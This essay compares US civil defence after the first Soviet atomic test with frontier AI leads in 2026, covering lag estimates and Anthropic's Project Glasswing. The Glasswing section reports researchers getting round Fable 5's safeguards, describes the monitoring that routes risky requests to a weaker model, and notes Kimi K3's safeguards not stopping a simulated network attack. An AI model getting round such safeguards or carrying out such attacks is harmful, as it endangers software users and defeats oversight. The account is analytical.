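After Truman announced the Soviet test, John F. Kennedy, then a congressman, complained that only one official was working full time on wartime disaster relief, and warned of "an atomic Pearl Harbor". His complaint was a little unfair, because other people were working on other parts of civil defence, but the Associated Press could find only about a dozen of them altogether. The Board sent the states bulletins encouraging them to make plans and pass laws, but not to set up working services yet. By May 1950 its staff thought the pressure had eased.

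North Korea invaded the South the next month. To measure the effect on the public, Jordan counted items about civil defence in the *New York Times*.

| Period | Items on civil defence |
|---|---|
| January to June 1948 | 9 |
| July to December 1948 | 21 |
| January to June 1949 | 11 |
| July to December 1949 | 32 |
| January to June 1950 | 51 |
| July to December 1950 | 366 |

Even the modest rise in late 1949 was not all due to Joe-1. Seventeen of the 32 items were about the military, and many of those probably covered Operation Lookout, which the air force had already announced in June. The Korean War, though distant and fought without atomic bombs, raised interest far more than the Soviet bomb had. The count is a rough measure, since New York was unusually active in civil defence and a newspaper reports what organisations do more than what readers think. But it is hard to attribute a sevenfold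 increase within six months to these flaws alone, and by the spring of 1951 more than a million people had volunteered.

The federal government wanted this organisation even less than before. Senior officials still did not expect an attack on American cities and considered it unnecessary to prepare for one. Soviet bombers could reach the cities only on one-way missions, which could kill many people but probably could not cripple the country, and the much stronger American bomber force could retaliate. The war had also made money, materials and trained people scarce, so civil defence now had to compete with rearmament for them.

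The cities, which were the likely targets, also felt shut out. Federal officials insisted on dealing with them through the state governors. The officials remembered the uproar in 1941 when Fiorello LaGuardia, the mayor of New York and first head of the wartime office, went straight to the mayors. In the spring of 1950 Fletcher Bowron, the mayor of Los Angeles, told Congress, "We do not know what we are expected to do." That August the American Municipal Association asked to see the national plan before it was published. The Board replied that this was a good idea but there was no time.

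### A hurried plan and a weak law

Paul Larsen, who had taken over civil defence at the Board in March, had promised the plan for 1 September. James Gobbel, the official responsible for the first volume, sent Larsen fourteen questions that he needed answered before he could write it, including who would pay, whether there would be shelters and whether people would leave the cities. The reply, on 5 July, answered none of them, and a few weeks later Gobbel's agency gave up the work.

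By late August the Board had nothing fit to publish. Jordan repeats a story, and sees no reason to doubt it, that the Board's new chairman, Stuart Symington, asked Colonel Barnet Beers at the Defense Department for help. Beers had worked on the provost marshal's study, the Bull report and the Hopley report, and his office soon produced a draft based on the Hopley report.

The plan, *United States Civil Defense*, came out on 18 September 1950. It covered the various services in 70 pages, where Hopley's staff had used 208 pages of smaller type, and it gave very little guidance on radiation. It also reduced the federal role to setting policy, offering training, coordinating help between states and providing some of the equipment, while the states would direct operations in an emergency. Truman (1950) called the plan "sound and workable" when he sent it to Congress, and wrote that states and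 local communities had "the principal responsibility" for organising and training the services.

Truman set up a Federal Civil Defense Administration on 1 December 1950, and that same month Congress considered a bill to give it a legal basis. Richard Graves, who testified for the cities, told the Senate hearing that he had first read the bill two days earlier. The House passed it by 247 votes to 1. Truman signed it on 12 January 1951 as the Federal Civil Defense Act, or Public Law 920.

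Jordan argues that the administration was giving in to the public and did not really want the programme to succeed. The evidence of haste is strong, but the evidence about motives is circumstantial, and some of it contradicts Jordan's view. In November the Board had rewritten its bill to give the federal government a larger part, but Congress then placed responsibility "primarily in the several States". Hopley had also wanted the states to run operations, so this weakness was not entirely new in 1950.

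The law required states to match federal money dollar for dollar, whereas the British government had paid 60 to 75 per cent of local costs. In 1951 Congress cut the new agency's request from $403 million to $34 million. According to Funigiello, lack of money and quarrels among cities, states and federal officials left civil defence "an idea without a program" through most of Eisenhower's presidency.

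Few people later remembered how the law had come about. In February 1951 a Library of Congress guide described the programme as "the product of several years of study and planning". Jordan thinks this undeserved reputation for careful planning protected the programme's structure from criticism. Supporters blamed the programme's failure on an apathetic public, a stingy Congress and a hostile military, but he argues that the failure caused all three attitudes. The million volunteers show that the public was not apathetic at the start, though enthusiasm that began with a war scare might have faded under any law.

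### Moving factories and government offices

The Bombing Survey had also proposed spreading out industry and redesigning cities so that a single bomb would destroy less. The Board's legal duties included advising on the "strategic relocation of industries". Dispersal makes most sense against an enemy with few bombs, who would aim them where each could do the most damage. If a country has only one factory making some vital part, building a second elsewhere deprives the enemy of a very good target.

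Rebuilding existing cities would have been extremely slow and expensive, but the government could have influenced where companies put new factories, and how strongly they built them, at much lower cost. The provost marshal's staff left detailed plans for dispersal and shelters until near the end of their preparations, after the country had a trained organisation. Delay did more harm to dispersal than to shelters, because a factory built in the wrong place in 1947 would still be there in 1960.

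The government struggled even to move its own offices. In February 1950, before he had started work at the Board, Larsen announced that government offices would disperse, perhaps to underground shelters 30 or 40 miles from Washington. Truman denied there was any such plan. By April Larsen was promising that Washington would remain the capital "whatever happens". In July 1952, according to documents that Funigiello cites, officials were still working on a plan to disperse government headquarters.

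### What could have been ready in time

Britain needed four years to build a civil defence service, which is a rough guide to how long the work takes. If the Americans had also needed four years, their finishing date would have depended on which of these starting points they used.

| Starting point | Service ready |
|---|---|
| Bombing Survey report, June 1946 | June 1950 |
| Bull report submitted, February 1947 | February 1951 |
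| Hopley report published, November 1948 | November 1952 |
| Public Law 920, January 1951 | January 1955 |

None of these dates falls before Joe-1. To be ready by then, Truman would have had to begin in August 1945, in practice by keeping the wartime office. But the danger to American cities came later, with the handful of usable Soviet bombs at the end of 1951 and the growing arsenal from 1953. Starting on Bull's advice would have been early enough for the 1951 bombs, and starting on Hopley's for the arsenal of 1953 onwards, but the work actually began too late for either.

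The figure of four years could be too low, because British officials had been planning in secret since 1924, before their public start. It could also be too high, because the Americans could copy British methods and recruit people who had served in the wartime organisation.

It is harder to estimate how many lives a civil defence service would have saved, but an example with some invented figures shows why heavy spending was hard to justify while the Soviet Union had so few bombs. Hopley's staff expected each bomb to kill 40,000 people. Suppose that the service could have saved 5,000 of them, and that there was a 1 per cent chance of the Soviet Union dropping five bombs in 1952; these three figures are invented. In such an attack, the service would have saved 25,000 people and 175,000 would still have died. Given the 1 per cent chance of an attack, the average saving would be 250 lives. At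 $403 million for the year, that comes to $1.6 million a life, although equipment bought in 1952 would have lasted for several years. The case for spending would improve as the Soviet arsenal grew, because the same service might have saved ten times as many people in an attack with fifty bombs.

The weapons were also changing. Hopley's critics had asked whether the next war would be anything like the last one. By the end of 1955 the Soviet Union had tested a true hydrogen bomb, and shelters built for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would have been much less useful. Britain had made a similar mistake in the 1930s, when it provided everyone in the country with a gas mask against gas attacks that never came. Jordan thinks even this effort helped, because it gave discouraged planners one job they could do well. A trained organisation can adapt to a new weapon more easily than a concrete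 shelter can.

Jordan concludes that the administration's reasons for opposing a full organisation were "well taken". That seems right about the 15 million volunteers and any large shelter programme before 1950. The CIA's forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 was probably not the main reason for waiting, since Truman's officials still opposed a working organisation after Joe-1 proved the forecast wrong. They correctly believed that the Soviet Union would not attack.

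This does not excuse the failure to plan. Until 1933 the British planned on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years, and for most of that time they treated France as the enemy, though nobody found that plausible. The assumption gave them time to think, and they could adapt the resulting plans when Germany became the danger. The Americans had similar freedom after 1945, and planning needed only a small staff. In the six months after the Hopley report came out, the 23 people still working in Hopley's office started 23 planning projects, with help from 48 advisory committees. Truman had asked for this kind of work in March 1949. Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, closed the office on 1 August, four weeks before Joe-1. He kept about ten people on under Colonel Beers, and a year later Symington had to ask them for a plan.

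## Estimating how long a frontier AI lead lasts

The atomic monopoly had one leader and one follower that mattered, and it ended on a known date. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, involves several leads at once. One laboratory can be ahead of another, American companies ahead of Chinese ones, closed models ahead of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and a company's private models ahead of the ones it sells. These leads differ in length, and people often cite the length of one when they mean another.

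### Whose lead over whom

The lead of one top laboratory over the next is very short. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many test results into one score per model. The top score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI 23 days later, to Google again in February 2026, and back to OpenAI after two weeks. The differences were smaller than the error margins, so none of them clearly shows a lead. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October's scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, all had 53.

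The lead of closed over open-weight models is easier to measure in days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which allows comparisons over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first public closed model to score as high was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

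Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Measuring the lag on release day therefore gives the lowest figure. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the lag over every day in a period. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months when it counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better, and six months when it required the open model to have the higher score.

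The United States' lead over China is currently almost the same as the lead over open-weight models, because the strongest Chinese models in these comparisons are open-weight. But Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, before it published the weights, so China's lag at that level was 52 days. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

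A company's private lead over the public is the hardest to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, was the first of the open-weight models Raschka lists to pass Fable 5's score. So the lead at that level was about five months from the public release, about seven from the restricted one, and longer still from when Anthropic's staff first had the model.

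Even invited outsiders see only part of what a company has. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

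### One model, several lags

Estimates of the lead depend heavily on the test used, as the evaluations of GLM-5.2 show. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares it with earlier models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a separate measure from the one Raschka used. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests its hacking ability, using both short tasks and long attacks on simulated networks.

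| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All capabilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

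Some of the spread arises because developers could have seen some tests but not others. On public mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 per cent, as did nearly every other model, so those tests could hardly show a gap. But on an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42, Opus 4.8 61 and GPT-5.5 78. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

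The lag is also longer on longer tasks. In a 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks because it had fewer simulations.

The disagreement is at least two years old. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o exactly 71 days earlier. But the research firm SemiAnalysis, using its own choice of tests, found that open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out that December, seven months after GPT-4o.

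### From a capability gap to a time gap

Raschka and Epoch AI calculate lags by finding when the leader had the follower's current score. Another method needs only two measurements and a rate of progress. It works with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours.

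Call the doubling time *D*, the leader's horizon *L* and the follower's *F*. A leader that doubles every *D* months had a horizon of *L* × 2<sup>−*t*/*D*</sup> *t* months ago. Setting that equal to *F* and solving for *t* gives the lag:

lag = *D* × log₂(*L*/*F*)

Suppose the leader can do 24-hour tasks and the follower 6-hour tasks. The gap is fourfold, or two doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling the lag is 7.2 months. The same formula can convert a lag into a ratio of horizons. A lag of 93 days is 0.85 of a doubling, so the leader's horizon is 1.8 times the follower's. If the leader is at 27 hours, the follower is at about 15.

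4o4-ai summarises a study of hacking skills that used time horizons in this way. The study estimated that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

The formula gives the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The follower will need the same time to reach the leader's present level only if both progress at the same rate. With the same fourfold gap, a follower that doubled every 7.2 months would need 14.4 months to reach that level, and by then the leader would be much further ahead.

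The formula also goes wrong if the doubling time has changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A doubling time from the slower period would therefore give a lag about twice as long as the true one. But if progress sped up because AI is doing research inside the leading companies, followers without equally good AI may not speed up as much. The leader would then pull away, even though the formula, with its shorter doubling time, would give a shorter lag for any given gap.

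The formula works only on a scale where doubling a score is meaningful, and many indexes lack such a scale. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-5.5 at about 158. From those scores, the formula gives a lag of eight days, but OpenAI released the models eight and a half months apart. For an index like this, the only safe method is to look up the release dates.

Finally, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that horizons are measured on tasks that, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear success criteria. It adds that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on METR's older set of tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

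Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. An error that multiplies the leader's and the follower's horizons by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged, so it does not by itself change the estimated lag. But Naam also found that horizons on real work were growing much more slowly than those on benchmarks. With a longer doubling time, the same ratio means a longer lag, so a follower could be three months behind on benchmarks and considerably further behind in useful work.

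### Chips in place of uranium

In many arguments about China, advanced chips are the one scarce input expected to hold the country back, as uranium was in the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb. The United States has restricted exports of these chips since October 2022, and American companies have far more of them than Chinese companies do.

The restrictions have not steadily widened the gap. DeepSeek, working with limited computing power, released its R1 model in January 2025, 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. According to 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, wrote in 2026 that it was "surprising" that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had.

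An essay for the Modern War Institute argues that chips are much harder to deny to rivals than uranium, because companies sell them worldwide. But the uranium blockade of the 1940s failed partly because the Soviets could find their own ore, whereas a country cut off from chips would have to build factories to make them. In that respect, chips may be the better thing to control. However, the essay also reports that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year, which weakens chip controls over time. The plutonium needed for a bomb fell much more slowly.

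A chip shortage may limit how many people can use a Chinese model more than it limits a Chinese company's ability to train one. Similarly, scarce uranium probably limited the size of the Soviet stockpile more than it delayed the first Soviet test. An estimate of the lag based on benchmark scores would not capture this kind of lead.

The other inputs matter too. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists nine constraints on the AI race, including data, electricity, engineers, money and public opposition. China has more than twice the generating capacity of the United States. The leading country can also change what it withholds. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest chip clusters mainly used that generation of chip. So a forecast that relies on export controls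 depends partly on predicting American politics.

### Cheaper routes, copying and theft

Analysts in the 1940s estimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb from how long the United States had taken. A similar assumption today would be that a follower in AI must use as much computing as the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The two models' scores are nevertheless within two points of each other.

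A forecaster who started from GPT-5 and assumed the same two-thirds yearly fall in computing would have expected an elevenfold saving to take 2.2 years. On that forecast, nobody would have matched GPT-5 with as little computing as Moonshot used until October 2027, but Kimi K2.5 did so in less than six months. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Kimi may do worse on private tests, but these problems would have to be very large to explain the 21-month difference. The leader's computing is a poor guide to how much a rival needs, even among American companies. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than 80 times as much computing for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

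Copying is one reason a follower can spend less. The CIA mistakenly discounted espionage, but much of the copying in AI needs no spies. Laboratories publish their methods, and when Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outsiders produced improved versions within weeks. A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. By the summer of 2026, the German broadcaster DW was asking whether American accusations of intellectual property theft might escalate.

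The number of months distillation saves is hard to estimate, because the followers also do good research of their own. A company that learns from a rival's public models can stay close behind but can't copy a model until it is released, so its lag would stay fairly short without disappearing. The release-day lags in Raschka's list fit this pattern: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But two groups of equally good researchers with unequal budgets could produce the same lags. If distillation matters much, a leader could lengthen its lead by keeping its best models private, but it would give up revenue, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell how far ahead it was.

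### How forecasts of the lag have done

"Catching up" is as vague as "having the bomb" was. It can mean matching the leader's score on one test, doing equally well on unseen tests, or offering the same ability to as many users. Many people who comment publicly on the lag do not specify which they mean, so their claims cannot be checked. DW, for instance, wrote that China had gone from being "up to five years behind" to being a few months behind, without naming anyone who had made the longer estimate.

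A few claims are precise enough to check. Scher and colleagues estimated a six-month Chinese lag. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models were three months behind on average, a measurement that could also serve as a forecast if the gap were assumed to stay the same. The most specific claim is in *Prediction*, where Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, named 3 December 2026 as the day someone would release an open model at the frontier.

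| Forecast or claim | What testers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China about six months behind (Scher and colleagues) | Six months for GLM-5.2 (CAISI); four to six for open-weight models (Epoch AI) | About right, or slightly long |
| Open-weight lag stays at three months (Epoch AI's 2025 figure) | Four months in early 2026 (Epoch AI) | One month too short |
| GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding (Z.ai) | Well below Opus 4.6 on a private software test (CAISI) | More than two months too generous |
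| Open-weight model at the frontier on 3 December 2026 (Dborin) | 93 days behind (Raschka) | Too soon |

Dborin would have looked nearly right six weeks earlier. On 23 October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, the measure he had used, three points below the leader. Then the closed companies released better models, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind in early December. (Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from time to time, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.)

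People often expect the follower to catch up too soon, usually because they trust early impressions of a new model. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match models like Opus 4.8 as an agent. Two weeks later, CAISI published much less favorable results. Lambert's surprise reflects the opposite mistake of expecting more computing to steadily widen the lead.

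The gap has both widened and narrowed. Epoch AI's average rose from 3 months to 4. AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, but cautioned that this narrowing did not predict whether they would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* showed a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's own index of hacking ability.

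So far, the best forecast of the lag in frontier AI has been that it would stay roughly the same. That kind of forecast failed badly in the 1940s because the Soviet Union was getting closer to a fixed target, a working bomb. In AI the target moves, so a follower can make enormous progress and still be three months behind. But for someone worried about a particular dangerous ability, the target is fixed, and the important question is when the first follower will reach it. If the lag holds steady at a few months, that will be only a few months after the leader does.

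## Using a temporary AI lead for defence: cybersecurity in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up soon, so the flaws had to be fixed within the adaptation window, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

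American officials had four years to prepare the population for a Soviet bomb but set up no working civil defence service. By contrast, many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. However, people could not repair flaws nearly as fast as the model found them.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, code that anyone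 can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on such code, and volunteers maintain a lot of it.

The partners searched their own code and open-source code for flaws. One early discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

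On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which had been rare in the first group.

### Finding outpaced fixing

In a first update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Companies like Mozilla could fix flaws directly because they controlled the code.

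Open-source projects took longer. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, then had to reproduce each flaw, check whether anyone had already fixed it and write a report for the maintainers. They had assessed 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical, and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. Maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

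Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied that day's totals to a security mailing list. About three months later, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through Anthropic's records again.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | About three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
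| Passed on to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last cell has two numbers because Anthropic's records disagreed. Its dashboard gave 421 fixes, but its list of individual flaws showed only 202.

Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low count of fixes in May: most of the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before the finder publishes a flaw still remained, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers had too much work. The later figures allow a rough check on the first explanation, because by then the 90 days had run out, or nearly, for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them.

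Between the two dates, maintainers fixed at most 324 flaws, or about 100 a month. If nine-tenths of the 26,153 findings are real, fixing them at that pace would take about 20 years. But the pace has probably risen since. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. He credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

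The model may have mattered less than who controlled the code. In three weeks, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software, more than twenty times the number of open-source fixes shown on Anthropic's dashboard in May.

On his blog, Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also objects that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic answers that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would put them at risk. That is a good reason to withhold details of individual flaws, but it does not explain why the company's totals disagreed.

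Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, calculated that developers had fixed only 0.8 per cent of what the model found. The figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because it compares fixes with unchecked findings and leaves out the partners' own products, such as Firefox. His comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

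### How large was the jump?

If Mythos Preview was only slightly better than models already on sale, restricting it could not have given anyone much protection. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and considered two abilities separately.

The first was turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this ability, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared the same month, was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview therefore led its main rival by about four months of ordinary progress, though the ranges overlap. Epoch AI found that sceptics who had seen no difference between the two models had been looking at an early version of Mythos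 Preview, or at tests too easy to separate the models.

Epoch AI was less sure about the ability to find flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing paid for far more searching than usual, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Of the five reports they received from Mythos Preview, only one described a real security flaw, and it was minor. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

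Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered. Garrity's severity figures suggest that the second advantage was limited, although a model can judge severity better than its predecessors and still exaggerate it.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was also measured in its praise. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up when AI hacking ability was already improving quickly. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

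### How long the window lasted

The window closed in stages, and the date depends on who needed the capability and what they wanted to do with it.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards |
| 12 June | 66 | Anthropic withdraws it after an order from the US government |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns |
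| 27 July | 111 | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3 |
| 23 October | 199 | Moonshot starts selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot publishes its weights, according to Raschka |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were good enough. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems monitored requests to Fable 5 and passed the risky ones to a weaker model.

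Three days after the release, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round the safeguards and have Fable 5 identify some flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it argued that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present, and that recalling every model with such a narrow gap would halt new releases across the industry. Still, it added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the order. By then, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government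 had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners.

Open-weight models are harder to control, because users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot recall them. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its score on a test of exploiting known flaws as 32 per cent, while leading American models averaged about 76, according to The Decoder. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete in April. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. So in less than four months, an open-weight model could occasionally do something that had set Mythos Preview apart.

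Kimi K3.1 Pro was much stronger. Moonshot gave it the source code of programs with recently published flaws and counted how often it could exploit them. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Open-weight model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
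| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |

Moonshot had removed security-related material from two stages of the released model's training. This cut the model's gain over Kimi K3 by about a sixth, from 57 points to 47.5. Most of the gain remained, perhaps because it is hard to teach a model to write and debug complex programs without also teaching it how they fail. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises Moonshot for publishing the comparison but calls the effect modest.

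AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that open models also help defenders check old code that nobody else looks at. This rule is reasonable for a follower, but it makes the release of dangerous abilities depend on what the leaders have already released. DeepSeek's higher score also shows that one company's restraint can achieve little.

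Attackers who wanted a freely available model therefore waited about four to seven months, depending on how capable a model they needed. Moonshot's test doesn't show that K3.1 Pro had fully caught up with Mythos Preview, so the wait for a model capable of the hardest attacks may have been longer. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which now looks about right or slightly too long.

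### What attackers did that autumn

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated tools made for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited no new weaknesses.

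Other countries reported something similar. Nippon.com wrote in November that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is a rate of about 1,600 a month, at least eight times the spring figure. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them out. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

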